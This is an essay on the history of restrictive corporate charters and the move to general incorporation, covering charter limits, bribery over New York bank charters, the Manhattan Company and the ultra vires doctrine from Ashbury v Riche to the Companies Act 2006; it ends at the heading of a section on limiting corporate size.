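# Restrictive corporate charters and the move to general incorporation

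## What a corporate charter granted and why it came with limits

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own and run it. A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation and states its powers and limits. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, people in Britain or the United States who wanted to run a business as a corporation usually had to ask the crown or a legislature for a charter of their own. Legislatures granted charters by special act, a law that created or altered one named corporation. Charters often included restrictions. A purpose clause stated what business the corporation could do, a capital cap limited the share capital it could raise, and a fixed term set how many years the charter would last unless the legislature renewed it.

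General incorporation laws replaced this system. They let anyone who meets stated conditions form a corporation by registering, without persuading a legislature. The early general laws kept many of the old restrictions, but legislatures later dropped most of them.

### What a corporation can do that a partnership cannot

Incorporation allowed a group to hold property for a common purpose even as its members changed. The English jurist William Blackstone explained this in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) with a case much like that of twenty people who hold a piece of land together. Unless they incorporate, they can keep the land for its purpose only by drawing up a new conveyance every time the membership changes. If they incorporate, the corporation owns the land, and members can die, leave or join without any transfer. Blackstone compared the corporation to the Thames, which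 stays the same river although its water changes every instant.

Blackstone listed five powers that every corporation had, whether or not its charter mentioned them. A corporation had perpetual succession, so it continued to exist as its members came and went. It could sue, be sued and make grants in its own name. It could buy and hold land. It had a common seal, which turned its members' separate assents into one binding act. It could make by-laws for its own government that did not contradict the law of the land.

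A partnership could adopt a company name, but the name was only a label for the partners. The jurist Simeon Baldwin, who surveyed early American business corporations in the *American Historical Review* of 1902–03, wrote that members of a corporation instead trade at the risk of an artificial person, to whom they give exactly as much money as they are willing to lose.

That separation of property protected both the corporation and its members, as the economist Joseph Davis (1917) explains in *Corporations in the American Colonies*. A member's private creditors could not normally take the corporation's property, and the corporation's creditors could not normally take the member's. The second protection is limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose ten people each put $1,000 into a business, and it fails with the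 $10,000 still in hand and debts of $25,000. If the business is a partnership, its creditors can take the $10,000 and then pursue the partners' houses and savings for the other $15,000. If it is a corporation with limited liability, each shareholder loses $1,000 and the creditors lose the other $15,000. Baldwin saw no injustice in this, because the creditors knew from the start whom they were dealing with.

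Investors understood the difference. The Bank of New York opened in 1784 without a charter, after the legislature declined to grant one. Davis's companion study, *Eighteenth Century Business Corporations in the United States* (1917), quotes a subscriber who refused to pay for his shares because the bank had no charter. Without one, he wrote, "every man is liable – however small his share may be", to the extent of his whole fortune. Five years later, the bank's directors told the legislature that this worry was still keeping subscribers away. The bank got its charter in 1791.

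Historians disagree about whether limited liability came automatically with a charter. Davis thought that it nearly always did, and that legislators seldom mentioned it because everyone took it for granted. He found only one charter that refused it, which New York granted to the Hamilton Manufacturing Society in 1797. Oscar and Mary Handlin, in *Origins of the American Business Corporation* (1945), argue that the old authorities established only that a corporation's funds were separate from its members' funds, not who had to pay when the corporation's funds ran out. They point to the Exchange Coffee House in Massachusetts, whose 1807 charter expressly made the members individually liable. The company needed a second act in 1808 before it could raise a mortgage "without personal responsibility".

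The Handlins' distinction is real and makes Davis's argument from silence look weaker than he supposed. Still, the Bank of New York's subscribers clearly expected a charter to protect them. The safest conclusion is that investors hoped to get limited liability from an early charter and often did, but could count only on the corporation's separate name, property and lifespan.

### A privilege that only the sovereign could grant

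Eighteenth-century English lawyers saw incorporation as a favour from the king, not the right it feels like today. Blackstone believed that Roman law let people form a corporation by agreement if their purpose was lawful, but in England, he wrote, the king's consent was "absolutely necessary". Parliament could also create corporations, but only with the royal assent, and it mostly confirmed what the king had already done. Courts upheld the principle even when no charter could be found. The City of London had acted as a corporation since before anyone could remember and had no founding charter to show, so the courts presumed that a king had granted one and that it had since been lost.

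Under the same doctrine, colonial governors chartered corporations as the king's agents, although their commissions rarely mentioned the power. Davis found that the nearest thing to an express grant was a clause allowing them to build forts, castles, cities and boroughs. This did not worry most governors, but in 1704 Lord Cornbury, the governor of New York and New Jersey, refused Trinity Church in New York a new charter because he could find nothing in his commission that let him issue it. After independence the state legislatures took over the power to incorporate.

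A sovereign who grants incorporation as a favour can attach conditions to it. Blackstone reduced the duties of every corporation to the single duty of fulfilling the purpose for which its founder had created it. A corporation that neglected or abused its powers had broken the condition of its existence, and the crown could challenge its right to its charter or powers through a court action called quo warranto. A corporation even needed a licence from the king to use its power to hold land, one of the five powers that Blackstone said every corporation had.

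As late as 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state that could refuse the corporate form altogether could also grant it to small companies and deny it to large ones, or confine a corporation to a single town. He was dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a case about a Florida licence fee that rose with the number of shops a chain owned. Brandeis would have upheld the higher rate for chains with shops in more than one county, which the majority struck down.

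### One charter: the Bank of the United States, 1791

Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in February 1791, and the main terms appear in Davis's study of the period.

- **Purpose.** The corporation was to run a bank, and American legislatures of the time forbade most banks to trade in goods.
- **Capital.** The figure was $10 million, at a time when no other American bank came close; Davis put the paid-in capital of all the banks together at $22 million to $24 million in 1800.
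- **Term.** The charter ran for twenty years, the commonest term among the bank charters that had one.

The bank also had a voting rule meant to keep a few rich shareholders from running it. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary, proposed a sliding scale. A shareholder had one vote for each of the first two shares, one for every two shares from the third to the tenth, one for every four from there to the thirtieth, and so on down to one vote for every ten shares above a hundred. Someone with 36 shares therefore had 2 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 12 votes. No one could cast more than 30 votes, a limit reached at 190 shares. In return for these restrictions, the federal government promised to charter no other bank during the charter's twenty years.

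Other early charters were far looser. When Massachusetts chartered the Massachusetts Bank in 1784, the legislature set no capital and no term. It only limited the property the bank could hold, kept a right to inspect the books, and barred the bank from using its funds in trade.

### Why legislators wanted limits

Some opponents of corporations objected mainly to the privilege a charter granted, rather than to the corporation's size. In 1785 New York's Council of Revision, which reviewed bills before they became law, objected to incorporating a society of tradesmen and mechanics. It argued that any incorporation gives one group of citizens a privilege that the rest lack, so only "the most evident public utility" could justify another incorporation. It also feared that the state would turn into a community of corporations, and in time into an aristocracy.

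Banks drew sharper attacks because people feared both privilege and concentrated wealth. When Pennsylvania's legislators fought over the charter of the Bank of North America in 1786, a member named Finlay warned that a foolish assembly might "parcel out the commonwealth into little aristocracies". James Madison told Congress in 1791 that incorporated societies in Europe were a powerful machine that could get their way largely without regard to the people.

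Critics' other favourite charge was monopoly. The business corporations Americans knew best from English history were the foreign-trade companies, several of which held exclusive rights, and Congressman Jackson of Georgia asked whether the colonists' forefathers had not crossed the ocean to escape "perpetual monopolies". Davis thought the word mostly misapplied. Legislatures rarely gave American corporations exclusive rights, although the Bank of the United States was promised them for twenty years and a few bridge companies were protected from rival bridges nearby. Critics usually used "monopoly" to mean a privilege not open to everyone, which fairly described any charter granted by special act.

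The fear of property held forever was much older. English lawyers called it mortmain, or "dead hand". A corporation does not die as a person does, so land it owns may never change hands again. English rulers had been legislating against this since the thirteenth century, mainly with the church in mind, and those laws created the licence that corporations needed to hold land. In his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Brandeis wrote that Americans had feared something similar from business corporations, which could absorb capital and never die. He wrote that they also feared capital would come to control labour. Fixed terms and caps on capital are the obvious answers to the worries about perpetual life and size.

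Legislators also wanted something for the public in exchange for a charter. When Massachusetts chartered the Union Bank of Boston in 1792, it provided for loans of up to a fifth of the bank's $800,000 capital outside Boston, with preference to farmers. Davis suspected that this clause did much to get the bill passed. Maryland authorised a fire insurance company to build a gunpowder magazine for the city and put it in charge of licensing chimney sweepers. Turnpike and canal companies could usually take private land for their routes because the public would have the use of the road or waterway.

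It is harder to say how much these fears restrained legislatures in practice. Brandeis wrote that they at first granted charters sparingly, and only for a specific benefit that the community could not get otherwise, but he was defending a tax on chain stores, and this history suited his case. Davis, who had gone through the charters, found less restraint. Baldwin had counted only six business corporations of strictly American origin in the colonial period, while Davis had about three hundred charters for the years up to 1800. Legislatures turned down few applicants, and when they did, it was mostly because of local objections to a particular project. The loudest attacks came before 1792, when people had little experience of business corporations.

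Applicants seem to have drafted the earliest charters themselves, and legislators then copied older models and added favourite clauses, so the limits followed no master plan. But Davis gave the opposition part of the credit for several kinds of restriction: fixed terms, voting scales like Hamilton's, caps on how many shares one person could initially buy, and the reservation clause, by which a legislature reserves the power to amend or repeal a charter.

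### From chartered companies to general laws

- **1600:** Elizabeth I charters the East India Company and gives it a monopoly of English trade with the East.
- **1670:** Charles II charters the Hudson's Bay Company.
- **1720:** Parliament passes the Bubble Act, which restricts unincorporated companies with transferable shares. It extends the act to the American colonies in 1741.
- **1781:** Congress charters the Bank of North America, which Baldwin counts as the first business corporation created purely by American authority.
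- **1799:** Massachusetts passes a general incorporation law for aqueduct companies.
- **1811:** New York passes one for manufacturers.
- **1819:** In the *Dartmouth College* case, the Supreme Court holds that a charter is a contract, which a state cannot rewrite as it pleases.
- **1837:** Connecticut opens incorporation to any lawful business.
- **1844:** Parliament lets companies incorporate by registering, though without limited liability.
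- **1852:** Ohio passes a general incorporation law.
- **1855–1862:** Parliament makes limited liability available to registered companies, and then gathers the rules into the Companies Act of 1862.

The question of what to require in return for the corporate form arose again in 2026, when Argentina and Delaware drafted laws for AI-run firms, in which AI agents make the business decisions. A legislature that lets such a firm own property, outlast its founders and shield its owners from its debts must again decide whether to limit the firm's activities, size and lifespan.

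## Granting charters one at a time by special act

### From petition to act

In the early United States, applicants for a special act began by petitioning the state legislature. *Rise of the Corporation Nation* (Wright 2009) lists the main expenses as paper, pens, publicity and postage, plus the time it took to collect signatures and get a bill passed. A committee considered the petition and, if it approved, drafted a bill and reported it to the full house. Both houses then had to pass the bill. In New York, the Council of Revision could still veto it until 1821, when a new constitution abolished the council and gave the veto to the governor.

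The finished act gave the corporation's name, location and line of business. It might also fix the capital, the number and duties of the directors, the shareholders' voting rights and their liability for debts. Some acts went further, such as the Bank of New York's charter, which named the thirteen men who would run the bank until the shareholders could hold an election (Bodenhorn 2017, *Opening Access*).

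A company that wanted to do something its charter did not allow had to get another act from the legislature. In 1823 New York chartered the New York Chemical Manufacturing Company to make acids, paints and dyes, and expressly forbade it to run a bank. The next year its directors petitioned for permission to run one, and got it. According to Wright, legislatures in many states passed at least as many charter revisions as new charters. A company that wanted to build a toll bridge over the Delaware needed a charter from the state on each side of the river.

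### What applicants paid and what the state got

Wright thinks many applicants, perhaps most, got their charters quickly and cheaply. Others spent heavily on lobbyists and bribes. Toll bridge companies had an easier time than mining companies because their public benefit was more direct, and small companies had an easier time than large ones. A charter cost more if the business would compete with the state or with a company in which the state owned shares.

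Legislators could not charge whatever they liked for a charter, because applicants could wait for the next session, try another state, or operate without one under private articles of association, as the Bank of New York had done. Several states removed the last option for bankers by outlawing unchartered banking.

Granting charters individually took work, but it let the legislature examine each project before it started and set terms for it. Bodenhorn (2006) explains in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* that voters wanted someone to check that turnpike and canal companies kept to the approved route and did not abuse their power to take land. Bank and insurance charters gave broad powers but often removed the shareholders' limited liability if the company failed through fraud or incompetence.

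The legislature could also bargain for money. When the promoters of the Bank of America asked New York for a thirty-year charter in 1812, they offered to lend $1 million for canal building at 6% interest and another $1 million to farmers on mortgage. They would pay the state $100,000 if it chartered no other bank in New York City for ten years, and another $100,000 if it chartered none for twenty. Bodenhorn also reports an offer of $400,000 a year for four years, but that is probably too high, since the total would have been more than a quarter of the bank's $6 million capital. Even without those annual payments, the offer gave the state a direct financial interest in keeping competitors out.

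### How many charters the states granted

Davis counted about three hundred charters up to 1800. States had granted more than a thousand by 1812, according to Sylla and Wright's *Scale and Scope in Early American Business History* (2024), which ranks the 500 largest corporations of that year by the capital their charters authorised.

| Sector, 1812 | Share of the 500 largest corporations | Share of their authorised capital |
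|---|---|---|
| Banking and insurance | 44% | 72% |
| Transport | 32% | 14% |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 11% |

Sylla and Wright (2013), in *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context*, counted 22,419 businesses that states chartered by special act from 1790 to 1860, an average of more than 300 a year. Together, these businesses had at least $4.58 billion of authorised capital. Hannah (2013), in *The Corporate Economies of America and Europe 1790-1860*, points out that manufacturers received about 15% of the charters in this count. Evans (1948), in *The Period of the Special Charter*, tracked eight states year by year and found three long waves of incorporation, which ended in 1821, 1843 and 1861.

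The count comes from the special acts, so it excludes corporations formed under general laws. Wright's *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics* reports that there were thousands of these by 1860. The count also includes every charter granted, whether or not the company went on to operate. Up to half of turnpike companies never finished their roads, and the railways had about $2.4 billion of authorised capital when investors had put in about $1.1 billion. Hannah says that American corporations were numerous but small, and estimates that in 1860 Britain still had more corporate capital relative to the size of its economy.

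Legislatures went on granting special charters long after general laws were available. In *From Special Privilege to General Utility*, Hamill (1999) searched the published laws of every state that still allowed special charters and found 19,998 granted between 1875 and 1996. A few years of records were missing, so she is confident the true number exceeds 20,000. She dates the real decline to about 1904. Her total can't simply be added to Sylla and Wright's, because hers includes cities and other public bodies, and neither count covers 1861 to 1874.

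### New York's banks

New York chartered 179 business corporations in the first decade of the nineteenth century, most of them to build turnpikes and bridges or supply water. But it chartered only 28 banks between 1800 and 1820, so a bank charter was worth a lot of money. Shares in a new bank usually rose above their issue price soon after it opened, so its promoters could reward a legislator by promising him shares.

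In 1803 the organisers of the New York State Bank promised shares to Jeffersonian Republican legislators, who could expect to gain $10 to $20 on each one. Erastus Root, a Republican congressman, saw nothing wrong with the practice and complained only that the fifty shares he had been counting on went to somebody else.

In 1804 the Republican legislature turned down a petition from the Merchants Bank, whose founders belonged to the rival Federalist party. It also banned unchartered banking and gave the bank until May 1805 to close. The founders tried again with the help of a state senator, Ebenezer Purdy. Six legislators later testified they had been offered up to fifty shares in return for their votes, with a promise to buy the shares back at $20 to $25 above the issue price, a profit of $1,000 to $1,250 on fifty shares. Some opponents of the charter said they could have had shares for staying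 away from the vote. The bank got its charter, and Purdy had to resign.

The Bank of America affair of 1812 was larger. The proposed bank would have three times the capital of the city's largest existing bank. Its Federalist promoters hired two prominent Republicans, David Thomas and Solomon Southwick, to win over a Republican legislature. Governor Daniel Tompkins accused five legislators of taking bribes and sent the legislature home for several weeks, but both houses approved the charter soon after they returned. One lobbyist went to prison. Thomas and Southwick were tried and acquitted after two crucial witnesses, a senator and the speaker of the Assembly, refused to testify.

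The bank's opponents had money at stake too. Ambrose Spencer, the judge who issued the warrant against Thomas, also sat on the Council of Revision, where he objected that the new charter would endanger every existing bank. He owned shares in one of those banks, the Manhattan Company, and acknowledged that he expected the shares to lose value.

The constitution of 1821 tried to stop the bribery by requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses to charter a bank. Supporters hoped that only deserving applicants would get through. Critics replied that applicants would just have more votes to buy, and the Chemical Company's request for banking powers in 1824 is some evidence that they were right. The company's lobbyist produced a list of senators and the sums, between $500 and $2,000, that he said a director had promised each of them. Another director testified that the company had set aside $50,000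 in shares for members of the legislature. A Senate committee cleared all the senators, and the Senate punished only its doorkeeper, who admitted extracting $1,000 from the company.

The two-thirds rule did reduce the number of new banks. The legislature chartered twelve between 1821 and 1828, none of them in the last three years of that period. By then most of the existing charters were within five years of expiring. Martin Van Buren, who became governor in 1829, led a Democratic party machine that its opponents called the Albany Regency. He won support for new charters with the Safety Fund Act of 1829, which made banks pay into a common fund to repay the noteholders and depositors of any bank that failed. An early version of the bill would have opened banking to anyone who met its conditions. Van Buren rejected that part because, Bodenhorn argues, the party would have lost a valuable way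 to reward its supporters.

Legislators chartered 64 new banks between 1829 and 1836, far too few to meet demand. From 1830 to 1837 the Assembly received 535 petitions for bank charters. Its committees turned them into 236 bills, of which the Assembly passed 134, and 53 became law. Some groups presumably petitioned more than once, so an applicant's chances were better than the one in ten these figures suggest. Eight members of the banking committee had to handle an average of 67 petitions a year, and 118 in 1836.

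Other applications had been taking up legislators' time for decades. Between 1784 and 1811 New York passed general laws for churches, schools and other non-profit bodies as their requests multiplied. Legislators in various states also saved time by keeping blank charters to fill in, which must have made them less likely to examine each case closely.

The Regency cared who received the shares. Each charter appointed commissioners to allocate them if people asked for more shares than were available, as they nearly always did. In 1836 the eleven commissioners of the Oneida Bank in Utica sent party workers to sign up as many Regency men as they could find. Many of these men had no money for shares and no wish to keep them, so they signed a printed form that let someone else sell their shares for them and that person covered the first payment of 10%. Within days, other Regency men bought the shares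 at a premium, and the original subscribers made perhaps $5 to $10 a share without risking anything.

This arrangement followed a rule that nobody could receive more than 25 shares. The bank's 4,000 shares went to 632 people in August, but by November only 226 people held them all, and Augustine Dauby, a commissioner, had 204. Four assemblymen and two senators from the county got ten shares each, and all six had voted for the charter. A grocer who got five shares told investigators that he had lived in Utica for fifteen years, collected taxes, inspected leather and been active in politics.

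The New York legislature responded in 1837 by requiring public auctions of shares in any new bank. It never chartered another bank, and the next year it passed a general law for banks.

### Two kinds of corruption

In *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, the economist Wallis (2006) distinguishes two kinds of corruption, although Americans of the time used one word for both. In what he calls venal corruption, business corrupts politics, as people use the political process to make money, for example by paying for votes. In systematic corruption, politicians corrupt business by deliberately limiting entry to a profitable trade, for example through restrictive charters. They give the places to people who will then have a reason to keep them in power, such as party workers who receive shares.

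The Merchants Bank's offers to legislators were venal corruption, and the Oneida Bank's share list was systematic corruption. The venal kind depended on the systematic kind, because nobody would have paid $1,000 for a vote if the legislature had not made bank charters scarce and then banned banking without one. This is why Wallis thinks reformers had to open banking to everyone. He regards venal corruption as inevitable and fairly minor, but thinks systematic corruption cripples markets.

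New York's experience mostly supports him. Prosecutions did not end the trade in charters, and the two-thirds rule made charters scarcer. Another law barred legislators from voting on charters in which they had a personal interest, but some took shares, used their influence, and then abstained. The scarcity did not bring the treasury especially high revenue either. Before the Civil War, banks provided about a fifth of government revenue in the average state. In New York they provided more than a tenth in only one decade, perhaps partly because the party's friends owned the banks and did not want to pay more.

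It is less certain that the banks favoured one party in their lending once they opened. The historian Brian Murphy has argued that there is little direct evidence of this, and that few financiers would turn down a profitable loan for political reasons. Bodenhorn (2021), in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York*, replies that so many people wanted loans that a bank could choose among good borrowers by party without giving up profit. His argument explains how a bank could have discriminated, but doesn't establish how often any bank did. The evidence about who got the shares is much stronger, because investigators published the Oneida Bank's shareholder lists and took testimony from the people involved.

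### States that granted charters freely

New York's banks were an extreme case. By the 1830s and 1840s, Hannah argues, special charters in the United States were so cheap and plentiful that the system hardly differed from free registration. A state that granted nearly every request was no longer using charters to decide which companies should exist. Hannah doubts that legislators were generally overworked, since the country had three dozen legislatures by 1860, most with small constituencies and time to spare. The legal historian Willard Hurst, whose work Hamill continued, thought that special charters survived mainly through inefficiency, not widespread corruption.

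Massachusetts moved away from partisan chartering even in banking. Its Federalist legislators chartered banks for Federalists until 1811, when the Republicans won power, chartered banks of their own and threatened not to renew the old ones. The Federalists regained control in 1812 and renewed them. After that, the parties seem to have tacitly agreed to judge applicants on their qualifications and on local demand for credit, according to research by Qian Lu and John Wallis that Bodenhorn summarises. Between 1815 and 1837 bank capital in Massachusetts rose from about $23 to $55 per person, while in New York it stayed at about $16. The states differed in other ways, and Massachusetts started with more bank capital per person, but both were still chartering banks by special act.

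## Limiting what a corporation may do

### How a purpose clause worked

In the early United States, purpose clauses often named a public service as the company's business. Guenther (2019), in *Of Bodies Politic and Pecuniary*, explains that states had little cash and badly needed roads and bridges, so they gave companies tax exemptions and the power to take private land. A purpose clause tied those favours to the road or bridge that the public wanted.

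The clause limited a company because a corporation could do only what its charter authorised, while a person may do anything the law does not forbid. Judge Sutherland, in *People v. President, Directors* (1832), called the rule for corporations well established in New York and England. He quoted an earlier judge's view that a list of powers is "an implied prohibition of the exercise of other and distinct powers".

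No charter could list every act that a business involves, so courts added the powers a company needed to carry out its stated purpose. A company chartered to build a toll bridge could buy stone and hire masons even if its charter mentioned neither, but it could not use the tolls to open a brewery.

Opening the brewery would be ultra vires, or beyond the company's powers. Courts differed on whether a contract for the brewery was valid. Under the strictest version of the rule, it was void, so neither side could enforce it and the shareholders could not make it valid by approving it later. Under a milder version, the contract stood unless someone with a right to object, such as a shareholder or the state, challenged it. Many American state courts also refused to let a company plead ultra vires once it had received the benefit of a contract.

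### Limits on land and on shares

Legislatures often reinforced a purpose clause by restricting the land a corporation could own. The Bank of the United States could own land only for its own premises, or when it took the land as security or payment for a debt. This rule stopped the bank from using its capital to speculate in land. The exception for debts made it easier for the bank to lend to farmers, because it could take over a defaulting borrower's farm. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1874 barred corporations both from any business that their charters did not expressly authorise and from holding more land than their business needed.

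In Britain, the old fear that corporations would hold land forever lasted longest for charities. The Companies Act of 1862 let trading companies hold land freely, but a company formed for religion, charity or another non-profit purpose needed official permission to hold more than two acres.

A company could also get around its purpose clause by buying shares in other companies. A bank that was not allowed to make cotton cloth, for example, could buy control of a cotton mill. American courts therefore generally held that a corporation needed express authority to buy another corporation's shares, and New York's 1848 general law for manufacturers prohibited such purchases outright. This limit mattered much less after New Jersey began to allow holding companies at the end of the 1880s.

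### The Manhattan Company

New York's legislature chartered the Manhattan Company in 1799 to supply New York City with water, and within months the company had opened a bank. Yellow fever had struck the city the year before, and many people blamed the dirty water. A doctor named Joseph Browne proposed to pipe in fresh water from the Bronx River through a private company with $200,000 of capital. *Dirty Water* (Ferguson and Poole, 2020) describes how Browne's brother-in-law Aaron Burr, a leading member of the state Assembly, greatly expanded the plan.

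The city's council first wanted a public waterworks. Burr brought a group of prominent citizens to see the mayor, and one of them, Alexander Hamilton, argued that the city and state could not afford one. The council agreed to a private company with $1 million of capital, a third of it reserved for the city. But the bill that Burr's ally introduced on 27 March set the company's capital at $2 million and offered the city only a small fraction of the shares. A committee of three approved it the next morning, without the usual debate, and it became law on 2 April.

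One clause in the Manhattan Company's charter let it put its "surplus capital" into public or other stock, or into "any monied transactions or operations" that broke no state or federal law. The first part gave the express authority that a company needed to buy shares. The second part let it run a bank, because in 1799 New York had no law against banking without a charter. The state banned unchartered banking in 1804 but expressly exempted the Manhattan Company.

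The bank opened on Wall Street in September 1799. The company spent only $100,000, a twentieth of its authorised capital, on the waterworks. It dropped the Bronx River plan, drew water from wells in the city and built a reservoir a tenth of the planned size.

Ferguson and Poole describe Burr's conduct as deception, but he may not have fooled everyone. The bank's own history, *Bank of the Manhattan Company, Chartered 1799*, attributes the clause to uncertainty about what the waterworks would cost. It reports that opponents fought the charter for that reason but lost because the city badly needed water. The bank had an obvious interest in this kinder version. Still, any legislator could have read the clause, though the bill passed in six days, which left little time to read it closely. By 1808 the legislature knew about the bank. It passed an act that would have let the company use its whole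 capital in the same way if it sold the waterworks to the city. The sale never happened, but the state used the act to buy 1,000 shares.

The state later sued, arguing that the company had forfeited its charter by failing to supply water and had no right to bank. In 1832 Sutherland rejected both arguments. He accepted that the legislature had mainly wanted water, since eight of the charter's ten sections dealt with it. But he considered lending plainly a "monied" operation, and he read "surplus" to include any capital the company did not need yet. The company could therefore call in its shareholders' money and lend some of it while it was still preparing to lay pipes.

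The argument about water failed partly because the charter required the company to supply only those citizens who agreed to its terms, and the attorney general had not named anyone who had asked for water and been refused. The state had also weakened its own case by collecting dividends and voting for the company's directors since 1809, and by depositing public money in the bank. Sutherland thought the state could hardly claim not to have known what the company was doing.

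A tighter draft would have defined surplus capital as money left over once the waterworks was supplying the city, and limited it to safe investments such as government debt. It would also have forbidden the company to take deposits, issue notes as money or discount notes (buy people's written promises to pay for less than their face value, which was how banks usually lent). New York's lawmakers had learned this by 1823, when they wrote a ban on banking into the Chemical Company's charter. In 1827 they extended the ban to every corporation without an express banking charter, so that none could claim banking powers "by any implication or construction".

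The new rule came too late to affect the Manhattan Company. Sutherland held that the state could not take back a power it had granted in a charter unless it had reserved the right to do so. The company also still had to supply water. Ferguson and Poole write that a bank employee pumped water at the old site every day until 1923 to preserve the charter.

### Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche

By the 1860s, founders of British companies could register without asking Parliament for a charter, but they still had to state the company's purpose in the "objects clause" of a public document called the memorandum of association. The state no longer chose a company's line of business, but courts still had to decide whether the objects clause bound the company.

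In 1875 the House of Lords ruled on whether a company was bound by a contract outside its stated objects. The objects clause of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company allowed it to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and equipment, to trade in materials such as coal and timber, and to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium, from Antwerp to Tournai, and contracted with Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and when Riche sued, it argued that its objects clause had never allowed it to make the contract.

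Riche won at first, and his victory stood because the judges on appeal split evenly. One of them, Mr Justice Blackburn, argued that a corporation can normally make any contract unless Parliament takes that power away, and he found nothing in the Companies Act of 1862 that did so. In his view, the objects clause was an agreement among the shareholders about what the directors could do with their money, and it did not make the company legally incapable of doing anything else.

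The Lords disagreed. They read "general contractors" as covering only work connected with mechanical engineering, and held that the Act confined a company to its registered objects. The contract was void from the start, and even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have ratified it.

Riche bore the loss and could not recover damages because, in law, there had never been a contract. The company escaped a bargain that its directors had made, so its shareholders benefited from the directors' mistake. The justification was that the memorandum was on a public register and Riche could have read it. A student guide, LawTeacher's *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (2018), calls such checks impractical, and that seems fair. Someone building a railway in Belgium would have had to check an English register and predict how the Lords would read "general contractors" in a case that divided English judges.

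### How companies escaped the limit

Courts began to soften the rule within a few years. In an 1880 case about the Great Eastern Railway, Lord Selborne said that acts "incidental to, or consequential upon" a company's authorised business were within its powers unless the law expressly prohibited them. This helped companies in borderline cases, but a company still could not start a different business.

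Lawyers' more thorough solution was to list every business a company might conceivably want to enter. They often added that each item was a separate object, so a court could not treat one as the main business and the rest as mere support for it. The House of Lords considered such a clause in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), where a company set up to run rubber and tobacco estates had underwritten shares in an oil company. The Lords disliked the drafting but held that the transaction was within the company's objects.

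In that case Lord Parker said that an objects clause protected both the shareholders and the people who dealt with the company. As LawTeacher points out, the two groups wanted different things from it. Shareholders could learn from a narrow clause how the directors would use their money, but a supplier's contract was less likely to be void if the clause was wide. Company founders usually chose a wide clause, which was also more convenient for their directors.

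In 1966 the Court of Appeal accepted a clause that barely limited a company's directors, because the limit depended on their own opinion. The clause let Bell Houses, a housing developer, carry on any business that its directors thought would go well with its existing business. Bell Houses had charged City Wall Properties a fee for introducing the company to a source of finance, and City Wall refused to pay, arguing that arranging finance was outside Bell Houses' objects. The court held that the clause covered this work.

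Parliament then gradually removed what was left of the rule. In 1972, as Britain prepared to join the European Communities, it gave some protection to outsiders who dealt with a company in good faith. A 1989 amendment allowed a company to register as a "general commercial company", which could carry on any trade. According to UKCorporator's *Objects Clause and Section 3A of the Companies Act 1985*, the change was a response to the wordy clauses that lawyers had been writing. Many lawyers kept writing long clauses as a precaution.

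Companies no longer have to state any objects, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). Under section 31 of the act, *Statement of company's objects*, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles (its internal rules) specifically restrict them. Even then, the restriction does not make a contract with an outsider void. The change took effect for new companies in October 2009. *Remember the memorandum* (2017), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that older companies could still face uncertainty about how to read the objects they registered under the previous law.

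American legislatures moved in the same direction, some of them much earlier. Connecticut opened incorporation to any lawful business in 1837, although founders still had to state which business they planned to pursue. Guenther argues that, as general incorporation laws spread and manufacturing grew, the purpose of American business corporations shifted from public service to private profit. That made the purpose clause less useful. In a turnpike charter, the clause made sure that the public got its road, but it is hard to see how the public benefited from limiting a manufacturer to one product.

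Since 1967, Delaware companies have needed to say only that they will engage in "any lawful act or activity", though the state's 2026 draft for AI-run firms has its own purpose statement. Delaware's general corporation law also stops either party from escaping a contract just because the corporation lacked the power to make it. Shareholders can still ask a court to block an unauthorised act, the company can sue the directors responsible, and the attorney general can sue the company.

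### Who had a reason to enforce the limit

Shareholders had the most obvious reason to hold a company to its stated business. Someone who invested in a carriage maker might not want to own part of a Belgian railway. But shareholders had little reason to complain about a new business that was making money, and small shareholders might not hear about one that was failing until the money was gone.

Voiding a contract deprived the other party of any claim under it, but left more of the company's property for its other creditors. Ashbury's steel suppliers, for example, would have been better off without Riche as a competing creditor. But any of them could have lost a claim the same way on their next contract.

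Rivals had a strong motive to enforce a company's charter, but they usually had no right to sue just because the company had exceeded it. They could only press the state to act. The state could challenge the company through a quo warranto suit, but New York's suit against the Manhattan Company ended 33 years after the bank opened. By then the state had owned shares in the bank for more than twenty years.

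New York acted faster against the Utica Insurance Company, which had started banking under an insurance charter. In 1818 the state's Supreme Court ordered it to stop. The company's unauthorized banking then gave people who owed it money a defense. In the New York Supreme Court's *Utica Insurance v. Scott* (1821), the company sued a man who had endorsed a promissory note, which normally made him liable if the person who wrote it did not pay. The note was for $800, according to *19 Johns*, OpenJurist's list of the cases in that volume of reports. Scott argued that the company had no right to bank, and won. The same defense succeeded in *Utica Insurance v. Hunt* (1828).

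The company could still sue for the money it had lent, because the law made the note void but not the loan. But a merchant who later bought one of these notes would have held worthless paper through no fault of his own, because the court said that the notes were void "into whatever hands they may pass".

In all of these private lawsuits, from Scott's to City Wall's, the party that invoked the limit was trying to avoid paying. None was a shareholder or creditor trying to keep a company in its proper line of business. Four cases are too few to show how often this happened, and suits by shareholders may have been common too. But the strict rule gave anyone who regretted a bargain, including the company that had exceeded its own powers, a reason to search the charter for a way out.

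It is much harder to tell how often purpose clauses kept companies in their line of business. A company that turned down a venture because of its charter would rarely have ended up in court, so the cases overrepresent companies that took the risk. The best evidence that the clauses mattered is that companies took the trouble to change them, although some of the many charter revisions Wright found must have dealt with capital or other terms. Lawyers also would not have written page-long objects clauses if narrow ones had been harmless. But a company with money and a good lawyer could escape the limit by revising its charter or drafting a broad clause. Many companies would have kept to one business anyway, because it was the one they knew.

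Companies found it harder to get around a law against a particular activity. When New York ousted the Utica Insurance Company, it relied on its general ban on unauthorised banking as well as on the company's charter. Sutherland noted that the chief justice in that case thought the charter alone was wide enough to allow a bank. The ban carried a $1,000 penalty and also applied to individuals and partnerships, so nobody could avoid it just by writing a longer purpose clause.

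## Limiting how large a corporation may grow

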